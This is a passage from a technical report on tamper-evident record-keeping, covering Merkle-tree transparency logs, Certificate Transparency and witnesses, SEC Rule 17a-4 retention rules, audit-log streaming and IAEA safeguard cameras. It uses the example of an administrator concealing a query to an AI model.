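3. Combine h(1–2) with h(3–4) to get h(1–4).
4. Combine h(1–4) with h(5–7) and compare the result with the signed root.

If the administrator changed "userxyz" to "userabc" in the entry, the first step gives a different hash and the last comparison fails. To hide the change, the administrator would have to find other hashes that lead to the signed root, which nobody can feasibly do.

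A consistency proof works in a similar way. Suppose the auditor saved a checkpoint just after 14:32, when the log had three entries. The root at that time combined h(1–2) with h(3). To prove that the seven-entry log extends the three-entry log, the logger sends the hashes h(3), h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–7).

The auditor combines h(1–2) with h(3) to calculate the old root, then uses the same two hashes and the other two to calculate the new root. If both results match the signed checkpoints, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If an administrator edited the query between the checkpoints, at least one result won't match, because the signed roots were calculated from different values of h(3).

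As with a hash chain, the auditor must have kept the old checkpoint. Trillian is a widely used program for running such logs, and its documentation, *Verifiable data structures*, makes the same point.

Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof, so at 80 million entries a proof needs at most 27 hashes. This let Crosby and Wallach replace the hash chain's 800 MB trace with a 3 KB proof. Their 80 million events were four days of logs from 11 university computers, repeated 20 times. One processor core added 1,750 events a second and spent 83% of that time on signatures. It could produce more than 8,000 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, but only about 30 a second for events scattered through the whole log, which is still plenty for an investigator with a list of suspicious entries.

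A tree can also allow deletion under agreed rules. In one of Crosby and Wallach's examples, each hash also covers the largest payment in its branch, and the logger may delete payments under $4. If it deletes a whole branch, it can use the remaining hash to prove that every payment in it was under $4. A company could use retention dates in the same way to delete expired personal data and prove that it had deleted nothing else.

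### Certificates for websites

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the site really belongs to the bank. A certificate authority (CA) vouches for this by signing a certificate that links the website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers trust many CAs, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and issued fraudulent certificates. At the time, website owners had no list to check for certificates they hadn't ordered. According to Wikipedia's *Certificate Transparency* article, work on a public log began that year, and Google engineers submitted a draft standard in 2012.

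Laurie and colleagues describe the process that resulted:

1. The CA submits a new certificate to a log, usually just before issuing it.
2. The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a signed promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
3. The website sends the browser its certificate along with the timestamp.
4. The browser checks the log's signature on the timestamp and rejects a certificate that has none.
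5. Monitors download every new entry, recalculate the root, and look for certificates that the website's owner doesn't recognise.

The promise lets a CA issue certificates without waiting for the tree to update. But if the maximum merge delay is 24 hours, a fraudulent certificate can work for up to 24 hours before any monitor can see it.

A log operator could also sign the promise and then never add the certificate. To catch this, someone has to ask for an inclusion proof after the delay has passed. Browsers are best placed to ask because they see the timestamps, but a browser that asks about one certificate reveals which website its user visited. Laurie and colleagues suggest that browsers ask through an auditor they trust, or request proofs for a batch of certificates. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome has audited timestamps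 since March 2021. A month after that article, Google dropped its rule that every certificate had to be in at least one log that Google ran.

A correct log can still contain fraudulent certificates because it records whatever a CA signs. Somebody has to check the entries, and the CA then has to agree to revoke the bad ones.

### Rejecting what nobody logged

On AWS, userxyz's query succeeds whether or not anything records it, and no lock, archive or digest changes that. In Certificate Transparency, browsers require evidence that a certificate has been logged. Someone with a fraudulent certificate can keep it out of every log, but then browsers reject it. If they log it, the website's owner can find it. The log is therefore close to complete for the certificates that browsers accept. A company could apply the same rule to requests to an AI model, but the model's servers would have to reject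 any request that lacked evidence of logging.

An administrator with full rights at a CA can sign a certificate and skip the log, but has no control over the browsers on other people's computers, which reject certificates without the log's timestamps. If the same administrator also ran the software that checked for the timestamps, they could turn off the check.

The rule covers only software that enforces it. DigiCert, a large CA, used to let customers opt out of logging, and the unlogged certificates could still work in programs that don't require a timestamp. DigiCert ended the option on 1 June 2026 because Chrome now requires CAs to log every certificate of this type, even if no browser will ever receive it.

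Strict enforcement also causes failures. A post on certificate researcher Andrew Ayer's website, agwa.name, describes two new DigiCert logs that were on Chrome's list of accepted logs but not on Apple's. Certificates that relied on either log wouldn't work on Apple devices, even though the CAs had logged them. An organisation that copies this design must accept that a fault in the log can stop legitimate work.

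The timestamps also depend on signatures, so anyone who can forge a log's signature can make browsers accept a certificate that no log contains. Laurie and colleagues require logs to sign with RSA or an elliptic-curve method, so the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect these signatures too. A forger would still need a certificate that passes the CA's part of the check, and an audit of the timestamp would show that the certificate was missing from the tree.

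### Split views

An untrusted operator can get around both proofs by keeping two versions of the log and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. In a log of seven entries, an administrator could show the audit firm a tree in which userabc made the query and the security team one in which userxyz did. Each tree has a valid signature and passes every inclusion and consistency proof, so neither the firm nor the team can detect the split view alone.

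If the two readers compare checkpoints, they will find two different signed roots for the same number of entries. This proves misconduct, and the operator can't deny it because its signature is on both. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers, monitors and auditors to exchange checkpoints this way. They called the exchange gossip and left the method to a later document.

Eight years later the problem was still open. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede that a misbehaving log can get around their auditing by showing different views to different clients. They conclude that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party, which the design was supposed to avoid. According to *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), part of the difficulty is that communication between clients is hard to build and doesn't scale to large numbers.

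It instead proposes witnesses, independent parties that sign a log's checkpoint only after verifying that new entries were added without changing earlier ones. A browser or auditor can then ignore any checkpoint with too few witness signatures. This prevents a split view from working, whereas gossip only exposes it afterwards.

### The rule a witness follows

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then does the following:

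1. It checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
2. It checks that the old size matches its own record. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it has.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint as its latest.
5. It signs the checkpoint, adds the time, and returns the signature.

A witness has to save the new checkpoint before signing it. If it signed first and then crashed, it could lose its record of that checkpoint and later sign a conflicting one. Two requests that arrive together could also lead it to sign conflicting checkpoints, so it has to check the old size and save the new checkpoint as one indivisible step.

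A witness takes few resources to run because it stores only one checkpoint per log. It receives sizes, hashes and signatures, but never the entries.

According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's signature means that this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at that time. It doesn't guarantee that the entries are true or that no other version exists. A witness's first signature provides even less assurance, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint for comparison and has to accept whatever the operator sends. If an administrator altered the log before recruiting the witnesses, they would protect the altered version.

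An administrator with full rights over a witnessed log can still edit an entry in the short time before the next checkpoint. They can also delete the whole log, though not silently.

### How many witnesses can be dishonest

Suppose an auditor accepts a checkpoint only if at least k out of n witnesses have signed it. To maintain a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each version, or 2k in total. An honest witness will sign only one of the two versions, but a dishonest one will sign both. If f witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most

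(n − f) + 2f = n + f

signatures. The split view fails as long as n + f is less than 2k, so the largest number of dishonest witnesses that the threshold tolerates is 2k − n − 1.

| Threshold | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 of 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 of 15 | 0 | 7 |

One dishonest witness can defeat a rule that requires signatures from a bare majority of 15 witnesses. The operator shows one version of the log to seven honest witnesses and another to the remaining seven, and the dishonest witness supplies the eighth signature on both.

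On the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, Möller worked through the case of 5 out of 8 and reached the same answer, a single dishonest witness. If the threshold k is more than two-thirds of the witnesses, k honest witnesses are always enough to stop a split view. By that rule, a group needs at least four witnesses to keep working with one offline.

The numbers also hold only if the witnesses are independent. If one company runs five of the eight, an administrator there may control all five. An organisation that wants protection from its own administrator should count only the witnesses that the administrator cannot control.

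Even if every witness is honest, an operator could show a victim the newest version of the log while giving monitors a genuine but older one. The timestamp on each witness's signature partly solves this, because a monitor can see that its copy is stale. The witness protocol lists the problem as unfinished work and says that monitors may need to collect more signatures than other readers do.

### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

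In 2021 a single wrong bit ruined one of DigiCert's logs, Yeti 2022. Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, describes the failure in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). At 01:02 UTC on 30 June, Cert Spotter calculated a root for the first 65,569,149 entries that didn't match the one Yeti 2022 had signed.

Ayer reported the mismatch to a public mailing list, where Google's Chrome team said it had seen problems too. Later that day Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The hash of the certificate that Yeti 2022 returned for that entry wasn't in the tree. DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed its checkpoint. Ayer flipped the bits of the correct hash one at a time and looked for each result in the tree. Flipping the last bit of the first byte produced a match.

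Andrew Ayer's message in the incident thread gives both hashes, which confirm this. The first byte should have been 10110111 but had become 10110110. The other 255 bits were the same. Ayer called it "very bad luck" and thought the most likely cause was a hardware error from a cosmic ray or something similar.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It could not find a certificate to match the wrong hash, because finding data that fits a given SHA-256 hash is infeasible. Putting the correct hash into the tree would have changed the root, and the log had already signed and published the old one. A second root for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like a split view.

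An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had survived a similar mismatch because its tree was correct and only the entries it returned were wrong, so the operator could correct them to match the signed root. In Yeti 2022, the error was in the tree itself, at entry 65,562,066. Nobody could ever again verify a checkpoint from after that entry against the certificates, and the log could not prove that it included the entry, because the tree did not contain the entry's correct hash.

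DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Websites kept working because browsers require timestamps from several logs. Under the Chrome and Apple rules that Ayer summarises, at least one timestamp must come from a log that is still approved, while the others need only come from logs that were approved when they signed. In *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022*, however, a participant explains that Chrome was rejecting a certificate because every log that had timestamped it, including Yeti 2022, had since been retired.

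The tree allowed an outsider to find one wrong bit among more than 65 million entries, but not to determine whether a cosmic ray or a dishonest administrator had caused it. DigiCert's explanation is convincing because flipping a single bit would be useless for hiding a certificate. An organisation that adopts a transparency log for its own records needs to decide beforehand how to respond to such a failure, for example by closing and preserving the damaged log and starting another. Otherwise an administrator could blame an inconvenient mismatch on the hardware and quietly replace the log.

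### Failures from 2016 to 2025

Most log failures have had ordinary causes. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Two of the 23 came from cosmic rays and one from a security compromise.

The signed promise was the biggest weakness. Six logs failed because they issued timestamps and then never added the certificates. In another five cases, a log added certificates later than promised but did not fail. Ayer recommends that a log withhold the timestamp until it has signed and stored a tree that includes the certificate. The CA has to wait a little longer, but if the log breaks down before storing that tree, it has not yet promised to include the certificate.

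Some operators created conflicting checkpoints by accident. In 2016 one reused a log's signing key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to the production system's data. Both mistakes look like deliberate split views to a reader. Ayer estimates that better software and storage would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

### Logs and witnesses in 2026

Many operators have changed how they store their logs. Older logs keep their entries in a database, which can become corrupted or take weeks to restore. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, announced the end of two more Yeti logs after database failures that DigiCert couldn't repair. Newer logs store the tree as "tiles", numbered files that each hold a fixed block of the tree. A full tile never changes, so the operator can keep it in ordinary cloud storage. A company could also put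 its full tiles under a compliance-mode lock, so that entries would be protected from deletion and any changes would be detectable.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, has retired its database-backed logs. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page lists two production logs, Sycamore and Willow, which use tile-based software called Sunlight. One section of Willow closed in May 2026 with 144,660,325 entries, according to Let's Encrypt. An inclusion proof for a log of that size takes at most 28 hashes, or less than 1 KB.

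Tiles don't protect against faulty software. The network operator IPng Networks retired part of a tile-based log in September 2025, about two weeks after starting the log, because a bug had put incorrect data into the tree.

Several organisations now run public witnesses, but many are still for testing. In April 2026 Google was running development and staging witnesses and still preparing one for production. On its *Certificate Transparency* page, IPng Networks offers witnesses as a courtesy and promises to support its testing witness until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says that the witness's alerts don't page anyone. A company could use these witnesses today to try out a design. A company that needed signatures every hour for years would want a contract, which Google's team invites people to discuss.

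A new type of certificate may make witness signatures part of the browser's check. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, combines issuing and logging. The CA keeps a log of everything it issues, and other parties verify and sign the log's checkpoints. The certificate consists of those signatures and an inclusion proof, so it can't exist until the entry is in the tree. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones, and the design also reduces the data they would add.

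### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process by itself. It publishes a hash of every software release for the service's servers in an append-only transparency log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks a signed statement from the server's hardware about which software is running. It encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

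Browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged, and iPhones apply the same rule to Apple's server software. An administrator at Apple who wanted to read people's requests could write a modified release, but iPhones would refuse to send it anything unless Apple logged the release, and outside researchers could then inspect it. The protection depends on the hardware accurately reporting which software it is running and on researchers inspecting the logged releases.

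The log does not record requests or who made them. Apple designed the servers to discard each request after answering it, to keep users' data private even from Apple's own staff. Someone investigating a misuse of the AI would learn from the log only which software could have handled the request.

### Logs with secret entries

Certificates are public, and Laurie and colleagues forbid operators from restricting who can read a log. A company's audit log contains names, network addresses and perhaps the text of AI prompts, so the company can publish only the log's checkpoints. IETF's *CLL* (2026), a draft from August, describes a log whose entries stay with the operator and whose witnesses receive only checkpoints.

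A root hash reveals almost nothing about a large log, but consistency proofs can reveal more. For example, the proof from three entries to seven contained h(3) and h(4), the hashes of single entries, so a witness who received it would hold the hash of userxyz's query.

Anyone who has a hash can guess the input and check the guess by hashing it, even though nobody can reverse the hash itself. Suppose each entry contains only a time to the nearest second, one of 500 employees, and one of 10 models. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a day has 432 million possible entries. A computer that calculates 5 million hashes a second could try them all in under 90 seconds. When one matched h(3), the witness would know who queried which model and when. Short prompts and yes-or-no answers are just as easy to guess.

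A randomised commitment prevents this. For each entry x, the logger picks a new random value r, usually 256 bits long, and puts this in the tree in place of the entry:

c = H(r || x)

A witness who guesses x correctly still can't confirm the guess without r, and there are far too many possible values of r to try. The logger keeps r and the entry secret. To prove later what the entry was, it gives an auditor r and x, and the auditor recalculates c. The logger can't claim that the entry was something else, because it would need a different r and x with the same hash.

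The random values become as important as the entries. If an administrator destroys the r for userxyz's query, the commitment stays in the tree, but nobody can prove what it stands for. The auditor would see that a third entry existed and that the company could no longer open it. Locked storage outside the administrator's control would protect the values as well as the entries. A company that has to erase someone's personal data could delete both r and x, leaving a commitment that no longer reveals anything about that person.

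Checkpoints also reveal how many entries a log has and how fast it grows. A company that published one every minute would show competitors how heavily it was using its models. It could publish less often and at fixed times, or add dummy entries to hide the real number.

Keeping a log secret also stops outsiders from noticing false entries. Website owners can read the certificate logs and spot a fraudulent certificate, but witnesses who see only hashes would sign a log of invented queries. A secret log therefore needs an auditor who is allowed to read it and who chooses which entries to open without telling the operator in advance.

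## Securities record-keeping: SEC Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how long stockbrokers must keep required records and in what form. Brokers must promptly hand over any of these records that SEC inspectors request. In the 1990s, the rule made write-once storage a legal requirement for electronic records, and cloud providers still advertise their retention locks as a way to comply.

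### Which records, and for how long

The rule applies mainly to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A companion rule, 17a-3, lists many of the records a firm has to create, and Rule 17a-4 adds others, such as business e-mails. The current text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, includes these minimum periods:

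| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Blotters (daily lists of trades and payments) | 6 years |
| Order tickets | 3 years |
| Business communications, including internal ones | 3 years |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

Firms have to keep only communications that relate to their "business as such". The SEC (1997) explained that whether a message qualifies depends on its content, so a firm would have to keep an e-mail about a trade but not one about lunch.

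Rule 17a-4 covers business records but doesn't require firms to log who reads them. The SEC originally proposed that firms track all access to records on optical disks. The 1997 version required them to track only when someone enters a record or adds to one.

### From optical disks to software locks

In 1993 the SEC's staff let brokers store records on optical disks under conditions that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reproduces. Brokers had to keep a duplicate of each disk off site, and the disks had to be "non-rewriteable, non-erasable". A typical drive used a laser to burn a pattern into a metal film, so the medium itself prevented changes. In 1997 the SEC added the "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" requirement to Rule 17a-4 and allowed any electronic medium that met it.

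Brokers later asked whether they could use ordinary magnetic disks if the storage system prevented records from being overwritten. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted this, provided the system had a built-in lock against overwriting that nobody could turn off before the retention period ended. In 2019 the SEC confirmed that software alone could provide the lock.

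The 2003 interpretation rejected systems that only reduce the risk of alteration, such as by requiring passwords. It also rejected hashes on their own, because a hash can show that someone changed a record but cannot restore the original. By that standard, a hash chain or a transparency log would not be enough without locked storage. S3's governance mode would presumably fail too, since anyone with the right permission can bypass it.

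The SEC also advised firms to set up their systems to permanently keep any record without a retention period. S3 leaves such a file unlocked unless the bucket has a default retention period, which an administrator can remove.

### The audit-trail alternative

Brokers complained for years that write-once storage was expensive and of little use to them. Their working systems change with every trade, so many firms copied records into a separate write-once system kept only to satisfy the rule. LPL Financial told the SEC that its write-once system was costly to build and maintain. Fidelity said that write-once records were hard to search and that inspectors usually asked for data from the working systems.

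The SEC adopted an alternative on 12 October 2022, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). A firm can now keep records in a system that allows changes, if the system also keeps a time-stamped audit trail for the whole retention period. The trail must include:

- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record
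- the identity of the person responsible, if there was one
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

Suppose a broker's blotter for 1 June 2026 shows a sale of 500 shares. On 2 June an employee changes the number to 5,000, and on 9 June someone deletes the entry. The system must show both actions, including who took each one and when, and must be able to reproduce the original entry for 500 shares.

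The audit trail doesn't have to cover drafts. The SEC had proposed that firms also be able to re-create "interim iterations" of a record, but the SEC (2022) dropped the phrase after firms asked what it meant. A system may update a blotter all day, but the trail has to cover only the finished daily record. If someone altered the data at noon, before that record was final, this part of the rule wouldn't require a trace of the change.

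Industry groups had wanted a looser rule, like the one the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, adopted in 2017. The CFTC's rule requires "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because inspectors can't easily test whether controls are appropriate, but they can ask a firm to produce a deleted record in its original form.

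The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same protection as write-once storage. It probably does so against an employee who changes records through the firm's normal software, but not against an administrator with full rights, because the rule doesn't require the trail itself to be in locked storage. The SEC also said that its 2003 interpretation, which rejected passwords as a substitute for a lock, doesn't apply to the audit-trail option. If a firm kept both the blotter and the trail in an ordinary database, its administrator could change the 500 shares to 5,000 and delete the trail's entry about the change. The firm would be breaking the rule, but an inspector who looked only at that database would see nothing wrong.

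A firm can avoid this by sending the trail to locked storage as it is written. It can also keep using write-once storage for some records, such as e-mails, and an audit trail for others. The SEC acknowledged that its staff rarely asked for the locked copies unless they suspected that someone had altered a record. A firm that gives up its locked copies saves money on storage but loses the evidence inspectors would want if they suspected an alteration.

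### Who promises access to the records

Inspectors also need a way to get a firm's records if it collapses or refuses to cooperate. Since 1997 the rule has dealt with this through an undertaking, in which an outside party with access to the firm's electronic records signs a promise to regulators that it will download the records for them if the firm fails to do so.

Brokers objected that giving an outsider this access exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks. The SEC proposed replacing the outsider with a senior officer of the firm. NCC Group, a security company, argued that an outsider gives brokers a reason to cooperate from the start, because regulators can get the records without the broker's help. Since 2023, the SEC has let each firm designate either a third party with no corporate affiliation to it or one of its own executives.

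The executive must be a member of senior management who can provide the records personally or through staff. They can name up to two officers as stand-ins and up to three specialists with the necessary passwords and technical knowledge. The executive remains responsible whatever these people do. But the specialists are employees, and one of them could easily be the administrator whose conduct the regulator is investigating.

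A third party is more independent, though the firm still chooses and pays it. The rule requires the third party to have access to the records but doesn't require it to hold a copy. If that access runs through an account in the firm's cloud, an administrator with full rights can close the account or delete any record that isn't locked. The third party also promises only to provide records on request, not to check whether anyone has changed them.

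The cloud provider separately promises to help regulators reach the records "within its ability" and not to obstruct them. Companies that held records for brokers traditionally had to promise the SEC true and complete copies, but cloud providers said they couldn't do this because their customers control access to the files and often encrypt them. The SEC pointed out that a provider can still block a customer's access, and in 2022 it wrote the current, milder undertaking.

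| | Executive | Third party | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the firm | Employee | Paid contractor | Supplier |
| Must hold the records | No | No | Yes, though perhaps encrypted |
| How a full-rights administrator could interfere | Withdraw the executive's access, or act as the executive's specialist | Withdraw the third party's access | Destroy or withhold the encryption key |

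Of the three, only the provider necessarily has the files and is outside the administrator's control, but it makes the weakest promise. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, also wants to abolish the requirement to make that promise. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that SIFMA complains the requirement makes it hard to use cloud services and claims the SEC has "rarely – if ever" invoked it.

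### The Cohasset assessments

Until the 2022 amendments, the broker, the storage vendor or another expert also had to state that the storage met the SEC's conditions. Vendors who wanted brokers as customers therefore had a good reason to obtain an expert opinion in advance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all hired Cohasset Associates, a records management consultancy, and still publish its reports although the SEC no longer requires the statement.

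The provider commissions and pays for the assessment. Cohasset compares the product's features with the conditions in Rule 17a-4 and with related FINRA and CFTC rules, then gives its opinion on whether a customer who configures the product properly can meet them. This opinion is not an SEC approval or legal advice.

The provider pays for the report and has an interest in a favourable one. This matters less because anyone with a test account can check whether a locked file resists deletion. The bigger limitation is that Cohasset assesses the product, not how a particular broker uses it. A broker could cite the report on S3 while keeping its records in governance mode, or in a bucket with no default retention.

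### Messages that nobody captured

Rule 17a-4 requires an electronic system to automatically verify "the completeness and accuracy of the processes for storing and retaining records". The SEC explained that this is meant to ensure the system captures a record fully when someone adds it. The check can't detect an e-mail or text message that never entered the system.

From late 2021 the SEC brought a long series of cases about business communications on unapproved or unmonitored platforms, often personal ones (Holland & Knight, 2026). In the first large settlement, in December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business paid the SEC $125 million. It admitted that employees, including managers responsible for enforcing the rules, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal e-mail since at least 2018.

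A broker could lock every e-mail in compliance mode for three years, pass every integrity check and still have no record of a deal that two traders discussed on WhatsApp, even though no administrator had altered anything. Most traders who used other apps probably did so for convenience, not to hide anything.

The missing messages left no gap in the archives, so the SEC needed another record to compare them with. The firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their staff, and the SEC found that unrecorded business messages were widespread. In September 2022 it announced settlements with 15 brokers and an affiliated investment adviser, with penalties totaling more than $1.1 billion. An ordinary auditor could make the same comparison only if employees agreed to hand over their phones.

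The SEC says it brought 95 actions over these messages from fiscal year 2022 onwards and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties. The number of firms is higher because one action can name several related firms. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities*, only $71 million of the total came in fiscal 2025, early in the year.

The SEC's current leadership has turned against the cases. In an April 2026 release, the SEC said they "identified no direct investor harm" (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC also called them a "misallocation of Commission resources". A missing text message doesn't by itself cost an investor money, but harm is difficult to identify when the messages that might show it are missing. In 2003, the SEC called preserved records its primary means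 of monitoring whether brokers obey the law.

The legal duty hasn't changed. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) describes a fraud case against Arete Wealth Management in which the defendants argued that the record-keeping rule was unconstitutionally vague. The judge wrote that "as of now, the rules say what they say" and refused to dismiss the claims about unrecorded messages.

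The rule may change. In October 2025, SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) argued that the settlements showed how hard the requirements are to meet. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October 2026 included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". Whether a log is complete depends on the definition of what belongs in it, so if the SEC narrows that definition, some of the messages that brokers failed to keep would no longer count as missing.

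### What other industries could copy

Any company could adopt the rule's storage conditions by locking its records for a fixed period, keeping a second copy, and making one named executive answerable for producing them. Like the SEC, it could also favor results that an outsider can test. For example, a requirement to produce a record as it was on 1 June is better than a promise of appropriate controls. For an audit log, the company would also need to record who read the data as well as who changed it, which goes further than the SEC does.

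The inspections are harder for a company without a regulator to copy. Brokers must have their records ready for examiners at all times, and the people who sign the undertakings make their promises to regulators. A company without a regulator could give an audit firm similar access by contract, but it could also end the contract when the auditor became inconvenient. The auditor couldn't fine the company for a missing record or compel outsiders to produce their copies.

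Even where a regulator can enforce record-keeping rules, the protection depends on whether it does. A broker's employees have the same duty to keep business texts in 2026 as in 2022, but the SEC is much less likely to penalise the firm for losing them.

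## Records sent to an outside party: log streaming and nuclear safeguards cameras

Log streaming gives an outsider a copy of each record from the start, whereas the outsiders who sign undertakings under Rule 17a-4 promise to fetch a broker's records but don't have to hold any. The system that records an event sends it to a second system within seconds. If somebody else owns the second system, an administrator who deletes the original can't reach the copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used a similar method to watch nuclear plants that other people run, but in Iran the people who controlled the plants stopped cooperating.

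### How a stream works

A company that keeps its code on GitHub can have GitHub stream its audit log to an S3 bucket or to a monitoring company such as Datadog. According to GitHub's *Audit log streaming is now in public beta* (2021), the stream forwards every event "in near real time". This leaves less time to interfere than CloudTrail's slower file deliveries do.

The protection begins when an event leaves the sender. GitHub runs the sender in this case, so the customer's administrator can't edit an event before it leaves. If a company streams logs from its own server, an administrator there can change or drop an entry first.

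GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes "at-least-once" delivery, in which the sender repeats a message until the receiver confirms it. A lost confirmation therefore produces a duplicate. This is better for an audit log than sending each message only once, because a receiver can discard a duplicate but can't reconstruct a lost entry.

If someone pauses the stream, GitHub holds the waiting events for up to seven days. Suppose an administrator pauses it on 1 June.

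| Stream resumes | What the receiver gets | What never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Everything since 1 June | Nothing |
| 11 June | Events from 4 June onwards | Events from 1 to 4 June |
| 22 June | Events from 22 June onwards | Three weeks of events |

The receiver can have a stricter time limit than GitHub. Datadog accepts only entries from the past 18 hours, so pausing the stream over a weekend can leave Datadog without entries that GitHub still has.

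The customer's top administrators, whom GitHub calls enterprise owners, can pause or delete a stream at any time. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists a pause as a logged event, with the name of the person responsible. But after a ten-day pause, the stream resumes from a point three days after the pause began, so the receiver may never get the pause event. It should still get the event for restarting the stream.

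A log stream can also be incomplete from the start. GitHub streams API requests only if an owner enables this, and even then it includes only those relevant to security.

### When the stream stops

Suppose an audit firm receives a company's log stream, and the last entry is userxyz's query at 14:32. The firm still has every entry up to then, and nobody at the company can change them. But the firm knows only that nothing arrived for the rest of the afternoon. The company may have had no activity to log, a cable may have failed, or an administrator may have stopped the stream.

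A regular signal from the sender lets the firm distinguish a period without events from an interruption in the log stream. CloudTrail's signed digests for empty hours serve the same purpose. If the entries are numbered and 4,181 is followed by 4,184, the firm also knows that two entries are missing, though not what they contained. The numbers have to come from a system that the administrator doesn't control, or the administrator could drop two entries and renumber the rest.

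GitHub tests every stream once a day so that streams "do not fail silently", according to *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available* (2024). If it finds a stream set up incorrectly, it e-mails the enterprise owners, who have six days to fix it before events start to drop out. An owner who broke the stream on purpose would therefore receive the warning.

The receiver needs its own alarm for when records stop arriving, and someone to notify. A contract could require the company to explain any interruption within an hour, and require the audit firm to report unexplained ones to the company's board. The firm wouldn't have to prove tampering before reporting that the records had stopped.

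### Who controls the receiver

Under GitHub's instructions, the customer creates the bucket, or opens the Datadog account and copies a key from it into GitHub. The team that administers GitHub may well set up the destination too. An administrator with full rights who also runs the company's Datadog account could probably delete the copy there or shorten how long Datadog keeps it. Datadog's staff are outside this administrator's control, but they act on the customer's instructions, which the administrator gives.

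Separate logins may not help, because many companies let employees sign in to outside services through the company's own identity system, and whoever runs that system can usually sign in as someone else.

An audit firm with its own administrators and storage is a better receiver, unless the company can cancel the contract overnight and demand that the firm delete its copies. A contract that requires several months' notice and obliges the firm to keep existing copies for their full term would prevent this.

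A company can keep its monitoring tool and still have an independent copy of its logs. GitHub is previewing streaming to more than one destination, so the security team could use Datadog while the audit firm receives the same events. Comparing the two copies would also expose a deletion from either one.

### Readable copies, encrypted copies and checkpoints

An outside party may not need to read the log. It can hold readable entries, encrypted entries, or only the log's checkpoints, as a witness does.

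| What the outsider holds | What it can prove | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | What it received, and when | Every entry it received, without the company's help |
| Encrypted copies | That it received certain data at a certain time | The same entries, if someone supplies the key |
| Checkpoints only | Whether the company's log still matches | Nothing |

As with a locked archive, the administrator must not have the only key to the encrypted copies. The company could give the data to an auditor and the key to a third party, such as a law firm, so that neither can read the log alone. The auditor should also keep a hash of the key, because some common encryption methods let a dishonest sender prepare data that decrypts to different texts under two different keys.

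Checkpoints are very cheap to keep. One 32-byte hash an hour comes to about 280 KB a year, plus signatures.

### Cameras in other people's nuclear plants

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors can't stay at every plant, so cameras monitor the material between visits. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, an IAEA handbook from about 2011, reports roughly 1,000 cameras at 170 sites. A later IAEA article reports more than 1,400 cameras.

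The IAEA wants an unbroken record of nuclear material from one inspection to the next, which it calls continuity of knowledge. It sets the time between each camera's pictures to be much shorter than the least time anyone would need to remove an item. The camera should then photograph an item being moved at least twice, which also shows the direction of travel.

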